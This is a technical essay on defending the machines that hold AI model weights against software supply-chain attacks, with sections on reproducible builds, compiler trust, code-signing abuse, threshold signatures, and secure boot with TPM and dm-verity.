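A draft from SLSA grades this intake process by level. At the first level, the company records every package it brings in. The second requires every package, including the dependencies of dependencies, to pass through a configured route that verifies its identity. The third blocks ways around that route and isolates the route's signing system from the packages, so that a malicious package can't falsify the record. SLSA aims the third level at threats like Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm. The TanStack malware worked in a similar way. It looked up the victim's other packages and republished them with the same harmful code.

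The draft lets each company decide how long to wait before adopting a new version. A three-day wait would have avoided the malicious releases in several of these cases. Outsiders identified the TanStack packages within about half an hour. PyPI quarantined the malicious LiteLLM releases in March and October on the day they appeared, and the Agent Framework releases by the day after. The same wait wouldn't have helped with xz, whose first bad version was public for about five weeks before anyone noticed, or with SolarWinds, where the altered updates went undetected for months. Delay works best against attackers who hit many victims at once and get noticed, but someone after one company's weights has good reason to stay quiet. The company also needs an exception for urgent security fixes, and an attacker could disguise a malicious release as one.

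Companies can also build dependencies from source in their own pipeline. This removes the risk that a published package differs from its public code. It would have left the xz backdoor inactive and avoided the malicious March releases of LiteLLM. It doesn't protect against harmful code in the repository itself, as when an attacker compromised the PHP programming language's code server and inserted two malicious commits. Building from source is also a lot of work, since a large Python program may depend on hundreds of packages with their own compilers and settings. Some suppliers don't release their source.

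None of these measures requires anyone to read the outside code. Even SLSA's highest source level lets a company exempt trusted bots from two-person review, and it gives Dependabot, which automatically updates dependencies, as an example. For programs that can read the weights, a developer could withhold that exemption and have an engineer review what changed in each updated package. This is practical only if the list of packages is short, as PyPI already advises projects to keep it.

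## Rebuilding software independently to check what a signed program contains

Reviewing source code doesn't help if the build system then compiles something else. The provenance record can't rule this out, because the same build system writes it, but an independent rebuild can. If a second system, run by different people, compiles the same source and gets an identical file, an attacker could only have altered the program during the build by compromising both systems in the same way. Such a rebuild could have exposed the altered SolarWinds updates.

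On its *Definitions* page, the Reproducible Builds project defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can produce bit-for-bit identical copies of the specified output files. The software's publisher decides what counts as part of the build environment, which usually includes dependency versions, build options and some environment variables. A publisher can also specify one exact compiler file. This makes matching output much easier to get, but every rebuilder then relies on the same compiler.

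### How a machine uses several builds

Suppose the AI developer's build service compiles the weight-serving program and records the commit, the hash of every package and the exact compiler. Two other builders fetch the same inputs, check their hashes and compile the program again. Each builder hashes its output and signs a statement linking that hash to the commit. The policy check lets the program start only if enough trusted builders have signed a statement with the program's hash.

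Debian users can already try repro-threshold, an experimental tool that works this way. *repro-threshold v0.1.0 released* (kpcyrd, 2025) describes its rule as "at least X of my N trusted rebuilders". In a demonstration that Reproducible Builds (2026) covered in June, the tool asked two rebuilders to confirm each package, and an installation succeeded only if every dependency also passed. Users can exempt packages that don't yet reproduce, such as the Linux kernel, which is kpcyrd's example. Exempting the kernel would be a serious gap on a machine that holds model weights, because the kernel can read the memory of ordinary programs.

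Counting rebuilders can overstate how many independent parties have reproduced a package. The announcement *debian-repro-status 0.4.0 released* explains that a related tool omits this count because a user might list three rebuilder addresses that belong to only two operators. An AI developer can't send its private code to public volunteers, so it has to set up the other builders itself. DevGuard, a software security project, builds its containers on both GitHub and a German government platform and compares the hashes. If the same administrator controls both platforms, one stolen account may be enough to compromise both builds.

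Signatures complicate the comparison because the other builders shouldn't have the signing key. *Reproducible builds*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes a solution for kernel modules, which are code the kernel can load separately. The publisher builds the modules without signatures, then publishes the signatures as separate files. Anyone can attach them in a second build and compare the signed result with the publisher's.

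### Why the same source can produce different files

| Cause | What changes in the output | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | A tool writes the current date into the file | Give every tool the same fixed date, often through a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH |
| File order | A tool packs files in whatever order the disk lists them | Sort the list first |
| Paths | The program contains the name of the directory where someone built it | Use the same directory everywhere, or remove the name |
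| Parallel compilation | Tasks finish in a different order, or a tool records the number of processor cores | Sort the results before combining them, and fix the recorded number |
| Randomness | The compiler puts random numbers into internal names | Supply a fixed seed, the starting value for the random numbers |

Developers can look for these faults by varying the conditions. For example, one of the project's tools, disorderfs, changes the order in which the file system lists a directory's files.

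Timestamps, which practitioners often blame, explain only a minority of the failures in the largest study. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) studied Nix, a package manager with a very large software collection. They automatically searched the differences in about 86,000 packages that didn't match and found dates in 14.8%. Recorded environment variables, including the number of cores, and random build identifiers each appeared in 2.2%. The search explained at least one difference in 19.7% of the packages, leaving most of the failures unexplained.

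Some builds include randomness for security. The Linux kernel, for example, has an option to shuffle the layout of its internal data, which makes attacks harder to write. To reproduce such a kernel, every builder needs the same random seed, but publishing the seed would let attackers work out the layout. A company that builds its own kernel could share the seed only with its own builders.

Most mismatches are probably harmless, but somebody has to investigate them because they occasionally reveal a real problem. In 2025, a developer of the privacy-focused system Tails noticed that one part of the system no longer reproduced. The cause was a security problem in AppArmor, which restricts what programs on Linux may do (Reproducible Builds, 2025).

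### How much software can be reproduced

Debian tests the packages it distributes. Its rebuilders recreate the recorded build environment, compile each package again and compare the result with the published file. Levsen (2026), in *Reproducing Debian in the real world*, gives figures from May for "forky", the next release. Of the packages for standard 64-bit PC processors, 97.2% matched, as did 98.3% of the packages that don't depend on the processor type. The rate was lower for security updates to the current release, at 82.7%, although only 15 source packages were responsible for the failures.

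Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced in May that the project would keep packages from entering the next release if they are new and don't reproduce, or if they no longer reproduce. The team can grant exceptions.

Results elsewhere vary a great deal, partly because the tests measure different things:

| Collection | What the test covered | Share with identical output |
|---|---|---|
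| Debian forky | Current packages for standard 64-bit PCs | 97.2% |
| Nix | 709,816 package builds from 2017 to 2023 | 69% to 91%, generally rising |
| F-Droid, a catalogue of Android apps | 18,904 app versions that had matched when published | About 78% |
| PyPI | 10,449 recent releases without compiled parts | About 11% |

The PyPI figure comes from *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026), which tried two automatic rebuilding tools. One built 68% of the releases, and 15% of those rebuilds matched the published file. The other built 57%, of which 19% matched. Yet 98% of the Python packages in Nix matched in April 2023, probably because Nix recreates the original build environment, whereas the PyPI tools have to infer it from incomplete information.

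Many of the PyPI differences were trivial. For example, a package may record the version of the tool that packed it, so using a different version changes the hash. Dietrich and White wrote a program that ignores such differences, and it classified 60% and 79% of the rebuilds from matching source as equivalent to the originals. Equivalence of this kind is weaker evidence than an identical hash because it depends on the program's rules for what to ignore. A developer could avoid this comparison by running its own rebuilt copy instead of the published one.

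Builds also become harder to reproduce over time. The F-Droid researchers, whose work Reproducible Builds (2026) summarized in July, could still build 83% of the old app versions, and 94% of those builds were identical. Missing dependencies caused about three quarters of the build failures. A private mirror of the dependencies would prevent many of these failures. In an exchange with cen (2026), *Grep not actually reproducible on Arch but do we have a bigger issue*, kpcyrd points out that if two honest rebuilders confirmed a package at release, their confirmation remains good evidence. But the developer may be unable to reproduce the build again for an auditor.

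Rebuilding requires a modest amount of computing. The Nix study took 14,296 hours of build time, or a little over a minute per package. For an AI developer, the larger burden is probably the engineering work needed to find and remove differences between builds.

### PyTorch, CUDA and accelerator compilers

There is much less evidence for the software that runs beside model weights. PyTorch is a widely used library for training and running models. Reproducible Builds' test page *pytorch* lists Debian's package of version 2.6.0 as reproducible on standard 64-bit PCs in March 2025. However, that package runs models on ordinary processors, while AI developers usually run PyTorch with CUDA, NVIDIA's software for its accelerators, which adds a large amount of compiled code.

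Debian's 97.2% doesn't cover CUDA, because Debian keeps it in a separate archive for non-free software. According to Debian's copyright notice, NVIDIA supplies the CUDA toolkit without source code and doesn't permit changes to the binaries, so outsiders can't rebuild it. The PyPI study doesn't help either, because Dietrich and White left out 1,731 releases with compiled parts that neither tool could build.

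A rebuilt package can match the original exactly even if nobody has checked the closed-source code it installs. The Debian mailing-list discussion *pytorch and CUDA* (2023) describes a package that downloaded cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network routines, during installation. Rebuilding that package would have checked the downloader but not cuDNN.

A developer has more control over the accelerator code it writes itself. The forum post *Non-deterministic compilation when anonymous namespaces are used* describes a four-line file that produced two different hashes when compiled twice with CUDA 12.6, because the compiler put a number that changed on every run into an internal name. NVIDIA now documents an option that replaces such random numbers with values from a fixed seed, which can make the output identical. Developers who use it still depend on a compiler whose source they can't inspect.

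XLA, an open-source compiler for machine-learning programs, times several versions of a calculation on the accelerator while compiling and keeps the fastest. OpenXLA, the project that maintains it, warns that small changes in temperature or clock speed can change which version is fastest, and therefore the compiled program. Developers can save the choices from one run and make later builds fail if a choice is missing, or they can turn off the timing and accept slower code. Comparing the results of two programs cannot replace comparing the files, because even the same accelerator program can give slightly different numbers each time it runs.

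A developer can pin the hash of a closed library, such as one of NVIDIA's, to ensure that every machine runs the same file. Checking whether that file matches its source code would require NVIDIA to arrange independent rebuilds, perhaps by giving a few outside builders confidential access to that code.

### Three builders that share a compiler

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each of three builders, independently of the others. If the machine accepts a program only when all three agree, the attacker's chance of controlling enough builders is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000. If the machine accepts a program when any two agree, the chance is 0.00725, or about 1 in 138. Requiring only two lets deployments continue when one builder fails, but in this example it makes a successful attack 58 times as likely.

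Now suppose all three builders use the same compiler, and the attacker has a 2% chance of having compromised it. If all three builders must agree, the attacker's total chance of success is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.000125, or about 0.0201. That is roughly 1 in 50, and 160 times the earlier figure. Adding a fourth builder would hardly help, because the compiler alone contributes 0.02. The percentages are invented, but any shared component, such as a package mirror or login system, has the same effect.

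Independent builders normally use the same compiler. Debian's rebuilders, for example, install the same versions of the tools that the original build used, since a different version might change the output. Muto and Suzaki, in a 2026 paper on recording what happens during a build, warn that a rebuild may therefore repeat a compromised build without anyone noticing. Giving each builder a different compiler doesn't directly solve the problem, because two uncompromised compilers usually translate the same source into different instructions, and the hashes wouldn't match.

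### Checking the compiler itself

A compromised compiler can also survive a review of its own source. Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* described a compiler that added a backdoor whenever it compiled the Unix login program. The compiler also recognized its own source and added the same hidden behaviour to each new version of itself. Thompson could then remove the change from the source, and the backdoor would persist in the binaries. Anyone who rebuilt the login program with this compiler would get the same backdoored program. The attack was practical, and *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* describes a later demonstration with Thompson's actual code.

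Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test for this attack. It uses a second, unrelated compiler, and in the simplest case works as follows:

1. The second compiler compiles the source of the suspect compiler. The resulting program should behave as that source specifies, although its bytes will differ from the suspect's because a different compiler produced it.
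2. This new program compiles the suspect's source again.
3. The tester compares the final output with the suspect compiler. If the suspect is an honest product of compiling its own source, the two files should be identical.

A hidden alteration in the suspect compiler would be missing from the final output, so the files would differ. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on several compilers, including GCC. The second compiler may have bugs, but it must not contain an alteration that affects this test. Compilation must also give the same output every time, and the computer that runs the test must not interfere with it. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so someone still has to check that source for deliberate backdoors.

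In the example with three builders, suppose the second compiler also has an independent 2% chance of carrying a matching alteration. The chance that both compilers carry it is 1 in 2,500, and the total risk falls from about 1 in 50 to about 1 in 1,900. Outsiders can't apply this test to NVIDIA's CUDA compiler because the test requires the compiler's source code.

Bootstrappable builds start from a machine-code program small enough for a person to check byte by byte, rather than from an existing compiler. That program builds a slightly more capable tool from source, which builds another, until the chain reaches a full compiler such as GCC. GNU Mes, a small interpreter and C compiler, is one of the intermediate tools. People still have to review the source of every tool in the chain, and the processor and its built-in software must run the code correctly. A compiler built this way would also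 be a good second compiler for Wheeler's test.

### Wrong or harmful source code

Rebuilders can all reproduce the same harmful program if they start from the wrong source. In LiteLLM's second compromise, in October 2026, the attacker pointed the release pipeline at a repository with a lookalike name. Rebuilders who copied that name from the release's record could have reproduced the malicious version exactly, while those who had the real name in their own settings would have got a different file.

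A provenance record can be misleading even when nobody has falsified it. Dietrich and White asked one rebuilding tool for version 1.5.2 of the Python package freezegun and found that it had built version 1.5.1. The provenance record named the commit that started the release process, but the project had updated the version number in a later commit. For a machine that holds weights, the policy should therefore specify both the repository and the exact reviewed commit.

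The source archive a project publishes may also differ from its repository. Rebuilding xz from its harmful release archive, for example, would have reproduced the backdoor. In 2026 researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences built VCAligner, a tool that compares the contents of a release with the repository's history. The usual way to match a release to a commit, looking up the version's label in the repository, appeared to work for 85% of the 2,984 PyPI packages they tested. For the rest, VCAligner greatly reduced the number of commits someone would have to examine. It can help find files that never appeared in the repository, but if harmful code is in the repository itself, every honest rebuilder will compile it and get the same hash.

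## Stolen signing keys and valid signatures on harmful software

A machine that holds weights can't repeat the review and the rebuilds every time a program starts, so it checks a signature on the program or on its provenance record. A valid signature proves only that someone used the key, so the check passes whether the key's owner signed a good program, the owner signed a bad one by mistake, or a thief signed a bad one.

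Attackers can exploit valid signatures in four main ways. They may copy a signing key, or get the owner's signing system to sign their software without copying the key. They may pose as a software publisher and get a certificate from a certificate authority. They may also use a legitimate but outdated program that has a known flaw and still carries its old signature.

Most of the public evidence concerns Windows. A Windows publisher normally gets a certificate from a certificate authority, a company that checks the publisher's identity and signs a statement linking the publisher's name to its public key. Windows recognizes many authorities, and any of them can certify any publisher.

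### Copied keys

Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, included device drivers with valid signatures from two Taiwanese semiconductor companies. *Certified Malware*, a 2017 study by Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, reports that the worm's makers had stolen the companies' keys. One of the certificates, Realtek's, had also signed legitimate software both before and after it signed the Stuxnet driver. When the certificate authority revoked it from the date of the Stuxnet signature, the revocation also invalidated legitimate programs signed after that date.

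In 2022 attackers signed malicious drivers with stolen and leaked NVIDIA certificates, as *Microsoft Defender Will Be Defended* (2022) describes. An AI developer that accepted any driver with a valid NVIDIA signature would be exposed to the same kind of attack.

Signing keys are also sometimes exposed by accident. In August 2026 Mozilla disclosed that someone had committed an unencrypted signing key for some Firefox releases to a private code repository. Only a few employees could read the repository, and all of them already had access to the key. Mozilla found no sign of misuse but replaced the key, according to CyberInsider's *Mozilla rotates Firefox and Thunderbird signing key after GitHub exposure*.

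### Signing systems that sign the wrong file

An intruder who can submit files to a signing system doesn't need to steal its key. The attacker behind LiteLLM's October release, for example, had the project's own pipeline sign the malicious version. The Induc virus, discovered in 2009, infected the computers of programmers who used the Delphi compiler and added itself to the programs they compiled. Some of these programmers then signed and shipped the infected programs. Kim and colleagues found 93,016 infected machines in Symantec's antivirus data, and only 180 of them had the compiler.

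An attacker can sometimes get a valid signature without stealing a key, by submitting malicious software for signing. Since 2016, Microsoft has required outside developers to submit their drivers for testing, after which Microsoft signs them itself. *Microsoft Defender Will Be Defended* cites reports from 2021 that Microsoft had signed several malicious drivers by mistake. One passed the testing even though it connected to servers that controlled malware.

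### Certificates for impostors

A criminal group that Microsoft calls Fox Tempest sold signatures to other criminals from at least May 2025. It obtained certificates from Microsoft's signing service, very likely with the stolen identities of people or companies in the United States and Canada. Customers paid thousands of dollars to have malware signed, including fake Microsoft Teams installers that led to ransomware. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) reports that the company revoked more than 1,000 certificates and disrupted the group's service in May 2026.

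Similar abuse continued. Rogue Authority's *A signed “photo” that installs Python* (2026), a malware analysis that Anthropic's Claude wrote for a security blog, describes a November sample with a Microsoft certificate in the name of an audiovisual company. *Five layers deep* (2026), on the same blog, describes another November case, in which an Extended Validation certificate named a Norwegian chiropractic practice. Certificates of this type are supposed to involve stricter identity checks. Kim and colleagues had warned in 2017 that companies outside the software industry might be easy to impersonate, because they don't expect anyone to request a signing certificate in their name.

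An authority can also verify the right customer and then give the certificate to someone else. In April 2026 an intruder sent the support staff of DigiCert, a large certificate authority, a malicious file disguised as a customer's screenshot. The intruder took over two support computers and used them to read the codes customers need to collect certificates they have ordered. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* reports that DigiCert revoked 60 certificates and tied 27 of them to the attacker. Some of the 27 were used to sign malware that steals information.

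### Old software that is still signed

A flawed version of a program is still signed after the flaw is fixed. An attacker can bring an old copy to a fully updated machine, and the machine will accept it unless someone has blocked that version.

*Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026), by the security company ESET, describes 11 boot loaders, small programs that run before the operating system, which Microsoft had signed years earlier. Attackers could use any of them to run their own code at startup, even on machines that had never used the products the boot loaders came from. ESET reported them in February 2026, and Microsoft revoked them on 9 June.

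Attackers used this approach in early 2026 against diplomatic organizations in Central Asia. Their malware, BlackX, exploited a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in 2022. According to The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026), the fix also required administrators to block the old boot files by hand, and many organizations never did. The certificate behind those files expired on 19 October 2026, but expiry doesn't stop them from loading. The attackers needed administrator rights to install BlackX, so the old files let them hide and stay on the machine rather than break into it.

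### How often signed malware appears

Kim and colleagues started from antivirus reports on 1,053,114 malicious files with signatures. They removed adware and other merely unwanted software, then kept only files that at least 20 antivirus products flagged. This left 325 malicious programs, 189 of which had correct signatures from 111 certificates. Lowering the cutoff to five products would have left 1,136 malicious programs.

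To work out how attackers had obtained each certificate, the researchers looked at what else it had signed. A certificate that had also signed harmless programs probably belonged to a real publisher whose key someone had stolen or misused, while attackers had probably obtained one that had signed only malware directly from the certificate authority. Eight publishers answered the researchers' questions, and five hadn't known about the abuse. One said that every developer in the company could access the machines that stored the keys.

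In *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined a much larger collection, with 11,797 certificates that had signed malware. They relied on the reasons authorities gave for revoking certificates, but these reasons were often missing.

| Apparent cause | Kim and colleagues, 2017 | Zhao and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen key or misused signing machine | 75 | 238 |
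| Stolen identity of a real person or company | 22 | 184 |
| Invented or shell company | 5 | 114 |
| Unknown | 9 | 11,261 |
| Total | 111 | 11,797 |
| Revoked | 27 (24%) | 2,072 (18%) |

The table suggests a move from stealing keys toward deceiving certificate authorities, but the newer study could assign a cause to fewer than 5% of its certificates. *Issued for Abuse* (2018) provides better evidence for the change. It studied recently signed malware and found that by 2017 an underground market had become the main source of certificates for signing malware. These studies provide little evidence about state attackers who want a particular company's weights, because malware can be counted only after it is detected. In the newer data, malware signed with stolen keys went undetected for an average of 66 days, compared with 25 days for malware signed under a stolen identity.

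Many malware authors copy a signature from another program, even though it isn't valid for the new file. When Kim and colleagues did this to known ransomware, 34 antivirus products failed to detect at least one of the altered samples. Windows detected that the signature didn't match but still let users run the program. Binary authorization prevents this as long as the machine itself checks the program's hash and refuses to start the program if the hash doesn't match.

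### Hardware security modules and approvals

A hardware security module (HSM) is a device that stores a private key and signs with it internally. Other computers can request signatures but normally can't read the key. This would prevent most copying of the key, but an intruder who controls a program allowed to request signatures can still get them.

Unmitigated Risk's *HSMs Largely Protect Keys from Theft Rather Than Abuse* notes that many modules separate keys only into "slots", and that customers often let several programs share a slot because each new slot means extra work. An intruder who takes over one of those programs may be able to use keys meant for the others.

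Keys are also at risk when somebody moves them between modules. On 30 April 2025 the certificate authority eMudhra generated 16 keys and tested a script for transferring them to another manufacturer's modules. The script read each key into an ordinary computer's memory, and a faulty line cut eight of them to one byte each. A key of this type is normally a number with more than 70 digits, while a byte has 256 possible values. The Hacker News' *eMudhra Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise* (2026) worked out all eight keys, the smallest of which was 4, from public certificates.

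The weak keys produced valid signatures and passed two rounds of audits. There had been a warning in June 2025, when six of eMudhra's revocation lists were found to have invalid signatures, according to a report on Mozilla Bugzilla (2025). The company fixed this by re-signing the lists with the weak keys. It revoked the eight weak issuers in October 2026, then eight more in November because it couldn't show that the script had handled their keys properly. Two of the later eight issued code-signing certificates. The company says the modules worked correctly throughout. Comparing each certified key with the original would have caught the mistake on the first day.

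A developer can also require a person to approve every signature. This makes it harder for an intruder to sign files unnoticed, but a person can't tell from a hash whether a program is harmful. The programmers whose computers were infected with Induc would presumably have approved their own releases. Approval is more useful if the signing service checks the build provenance first and shows the approver which reviewed commit the file came from. The service should get this information directly from the build system, because an intruder may control the computer that requested the signature.

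### Short-lived certificates and transparency logs

Sigstore, a free signing service used mainly for open-source software, lets publishers sign files without having to guard a long-term key. The publisher or its automated build system logs in, creates a new key and receives a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. It signs the file and discards the key. A public log records the signature, and anyone who checks the file can confirm that it was signed while the certificate was valid and that the certificate names the expected publisher.

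Someone who finds a discarded Sigstore signing key a day later can't make valid new signatures with it, because its certificate will have expired. But an intruder who controls the publisher's account or build can request a new certificate. Users also have to trust Sigstore to protect its own long-term keys.

Fox Tempest's certificates lasted only 72 hours, but this did little to stop the business because the group kept obtaining new ones. Expiry doesn't cancel existing signatures either. Windows accepts a signature from an expired certificate if a trusted timestamp shows that the signature was made before the certificate expired. This rule lets ordinary programs keep verifying after their publishers' certificates expire, but it also means that signatures put on malware during those 72 hours can remain valid for years.

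A transparency log is a list that its operator can only add entries to. A running hash covers the whole list, so anyone who has saved an earlier hash can detect a later change to the old entries. After eMudhra's keys were found to be weak, Chrome's team searched the public logs of website certificates and found no rogue certificates, according to The Hacker News' *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software* (2026). A forger could have kept a certificate out of the logs, so the logs give much better protection if computers reject anything without proof of logging.

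Windows code signing has no equivalent public record of every certificate and signed program. Kim and colleagues proposed one in 2017, and Zhao and colleagues still recommend more openness of this kind.

An AI developer may not want to publish the names and dates of its internal programs, but it can keep a private log of signatures. An automatic check could compare each signature with the build records and raise an alarm if no build matches. The people who run the log shouldn't also control the signing service, or one intruder could misuse the key and hide the evidence. The developer could also make machines wait for the automatic check before they start a newly signed program, since a theft that takes minutes would be over before anyone read the log the next morning.

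### Requiring two signatures out of three

The Update Framework, an open design for software update systems, lets a machine require signatures from several keys. Suppose a developer gives three engineers one key each and requires signatures from any two. If an attacker has an independent 5% chance of compromising each key, the chance of compromising at least two is 0.00725, or about 1 in 138, as in the earlier example of three builders. Most of that comes from compromising exactly two keys (3 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.007125).

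A single key would give the attacker a 1 in 20 chance. The arrangement also lets the developer keep signing if one engineer loses a key.

Suppose one administrator can reset all three engineers' accounts and register new keys for them, and the attacker has a 5% chance of compromising that administrator. The total chance becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00725, or about 0.057 (roughly 1 in 18). This is slightly worse than one key that no such administrator can replace. As with the builders' shared compiler, adding more engineers wouldn't help.

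These percentages are invented, but the problem is common. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker used two stolen tokens to satisfy a two-person rule. To keep the keys independent, the developer needs separate devices and separate ways of recovering a lost account. Changing the list of trusted keys should also require more than one person. The Update Framework requires a minimum number of "root" keys to sign any change to the list, and the owners can store those keys offline because they rarely need them. The engineers should also check the program separately. If all three sign whatever the same build server sends them, an attacker who controls that server can get all three signatures on harmful software.

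### Revocation and minimum versions

When a certificate authority learns that someone has abused a certificate, it can add the certificate to a revocation list, but it has to choose a revocation date. Signatures made before that date remain valid. If the date is too late, some malware keeps working, and if it is too early, legitimate programs stop working, as Realtek's did. Among 1,354 revoked certificates with timestamped malware, Zhao and colleagues found that 322 had revocation dates that were too late.

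In other cases the authority can no longer revoke a certificate. It must sign its revocation list with its own key, and some authorities destroy that key once its certificate expires. Of 9,725 unrevoked abused certificates, 3,789 met the conditions for this problem, mostly because the issuer's certificate had expired. Zhao and colleagues call these "ghost certificates". Malware signed with one may pass Windows' check indefinitely.

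The revocation also has to reach every computer. *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) found that some computers went on trusting revoked certificates because they hadn't received the revocations. The check can fail even when a computer has the list. *Microsoft Defender Will Be Defended* cites a 2021 finding that Windows would load a driver with a revoked certificate although the revocation list was stored on the same machine. After eMudhra's October revocations, the maintainers of the programming language Go released emergency versions with the eight keys on a built-in block list (Checkmarx, *Eight Compromised Certificate Authority Keys Have Put The Internet At Risk*, 2026). Each company then had to install the update and rebuild its own programs.

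Setting a minimum version number is a better way to retire one outdated program than revoking a certificate, because revocation affects everything else the certificate signed. Suppose version 12 of a weight-serving program has a flaw that lets a user read its memory, and version 13 fixes it. The developer includes the version number in the signed data and sets the machines' minimum to 13. The machines then refuse version 12 if an intruder submits it, even though its signature is genuine.

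The machine has to store the minimum allowed version number where an intruder with administrator rights can't lower it. The minimum also stops engineers from going back to version 12 if version 13 crashes. They can add the security fix to the older code and release it as version 14, though this takes longer than restarting version 12.

### Why private signing is easier to control

Zhao and colleagues found abused certificates from 46 certificate authorities. An AI developer's machines can approve the developer's own programs without trusting any of these authorities, because the machines can hold the developer's public keys directly. A certificate that an intruder obtained from one of the authorities would then be useless for getting a program approved. The developer also doesn't have to judge strangers' identity documents, because it knows its own engineers and build systems.

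Replacing a stolen key is also faster, because the developer knows which programs should be running and doesn't have to wait for millions of customers to install an update. It signs its current programs with a new key, sends the new public key to its machines and removes the old one. It can rebuild any program whose signature it no longer trusts instead of searching for the exact date of the theft. It must also stop jobs that started under the old key, because removing a key usually affects only new starts. A developer that has never practised this procedure may hesitate to remove a key that half its services depend on.

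Fewer people can notice misuse when signing is private. Outsiders reported 11 of the 27 certificates that DigiCert tied to its attacker, and the company called itself "lucky" that a researcher's report helped it find the second infected computer. Nobody outside an AI developer would see a misused internal signature, so the developer has to look for misuse itself.

The developer still needs software from other companies, such as accelerator drivers. It can require its own signature on each file in addition to the vendor's. A thief with the vendor's key then couldn't get a new driver onto the machines without the developer's approval, and the developer could withdraw an old, flawed driver without waiting for the vendor to revoke it.

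## How the boot process and the Linux kernel refuse altered code

A machine can refuse unsigned programs only if the software that checks the signatures is itself genuine. On a Linux server, most of that checking happens in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the memory, the disks and every running program. An intruder who can replace the kernel can remove the check. The motherboard's firmware starts a boot loader, which copies the kernel from disk into memory, so an intruder could also start by tampering with the firmware or the boot loader. The checks therefore have to start at power-on.

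### Secure boot and measured boot

When the server powers on, the processor runs the firmware. The firmware starts the boot loader, which loads the kernel, which starts the first ordinary programs. With secure boot, each stage verifies the next one's signature before starting it, and the boot process stops if the signature is invalid. With measured boot, each stage records a hash of the next one, then starts that stage whatever the hash is. A server can do both at once, as Bohling, Mueller and colleagues (2020) note in *Subverting Linux’ Integrity Measurement Architecture*.

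Secure boot runs any boot code with an accepted signature, so the 11 old boot loaders that ESET reported in 2026 would have passed until Microsoft revoked them. Measured boot wouldn't have stopped them either, but it would have recorded their hashes, which differ from the current boot loader's. The record helps only if somebody compares it with a list of expected hashes. For a machine that holds weights, the obvious time to do this is just before a key service releases the key to the weights.

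Neither method can check the first code that runs, because nothing runs before it. Manufacturers usually build this code into the hardware so that nobody can change it later, and the server's owner has to trust that they got it right.

### How a Trusted Platform Module keeps the record

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a chip that protects the record of a measured boot from the software that the record describes. Each TPM has a permanent key, which the manufacturer can certify as belonging to a genuine chip, and a separate key for signing reports (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026, *PRA-TLS*). The private keys are designed never to leave the TPM. Version 2.0 of the TPM standard defines 24 Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), each holding one hash.

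Boot software can't write a value of its choice into one of these registers. It can only send the TPM a measurement, and the TPM combines this with the old value:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || means that the TPM joins the two values end to end before hashing them. Suppose the register starts at zero and the firmware, boot loader and kernel have the hashes F, B and K. A normal boot then goes as follows:

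1. The fixed startup code measures the firmware, giving P1 = H(0 || F).
2. The firmware measures the boot loader, giving P2 = H(P1 || B).
3. The boot loader measures the kernel, giving P3 = H(P2 || K).

Suppose an intruder has altered the boot loader, so that its hash is X instead of B. The genuine firmware measures the boot loader before running it, and the register becomes Q2 = H(P1 || X). Once running, the altered boot loader can report K while starting a different kernel, but the register then holds H(Q2 || K), which isn't P3. Hiding the alteration would require a value that turns Q2 into P3, and the best known way to find one is guessing, which would take around 2^256 attempts. Restarting the server resets the register, but the firmware then measures the boot loader again.

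An investigator can't work out from one hash which stage changed, so the server also keeps a log of the separate measurements in ordinary memory. A checker repeats the calculation from the log and compares the result with the TPM's value. If an intruder has edited the log, the two won't match.

A TPM can also "seal" a secret, such as a disk key, so that it releases the secret only while chosen registers hold the expected values. A legitimate firmware update changes those values too, so an administrator who forgets to prepare for one will need a recovery key to unlock the disk. An intruder may find that recovery key easier to steal than the sealed key.

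### A hash tree for the whole disk image

Measured boot ends when the kernel starts. The system's programs and libraries are still on the disk, and hashing all of them at every start would be slow. *AMORT-V1* (2026), a paper on industrial controllers, reports that hashing one complete software image took 0.39 seconds when the image was already in memory and 8.35 seconds when it wasn't.

A kernel feature called dm-verity avoids this by checking only the parts that the machine actually reads. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page gives an example with a read-only image of 1 GiB, divided into 262,144 blocks of 4 KiB. The person who prepares the image hashes every block. Each hash takes up 32 bytes, so 128 of them fit into one new block:

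| Level | Number of blocks | What each block contains |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 262,144 | 4 KiB of the image |
| Lowest hash level | 2,048 | Hashes of 128 data blocks |
| Middle hash level | 16 | Hashes of 128 blocks from the lowest hash level |
| Top | 1 | Hashes of the 16 middle blocks |

The three hash levels take up 2,065 blocks, or about 8 MiB, and add 0.8% to the size of the image. The 32-byte hash of the top block, called the root hash, is enough to check any part of the gigabyte.

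Suppose an intruder changes one byte in data block 200,000, counting from zero. When a program next reads that block from the disk, the kernel hashes it and compares the result with entry 64 in block 1,562 of the lowest hash level. The two differ, so the read fails and the program never receives the altered data. The intruder could also replace entry 64, but block 1,562 would then no longer match its own entry in the middle level. Updating that entry would move the mismatch to the top block, and updating the top block would change the root hash.

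The intruder must therefore not be able to replace the root hash. A developer can put the hash on the kernel's command line, the settings it receives at startup, and have secure boot verify them. The kernel can also require a signature on the root hash, which it checks by default against its built-in keys.

An intruder who can write to the disk can still corrupt a block in the lowest hash level, which makes 128 data blocks, or 512 KiB of the image, unreadable. The server may crash as a result, but it won't run the intruder's code.

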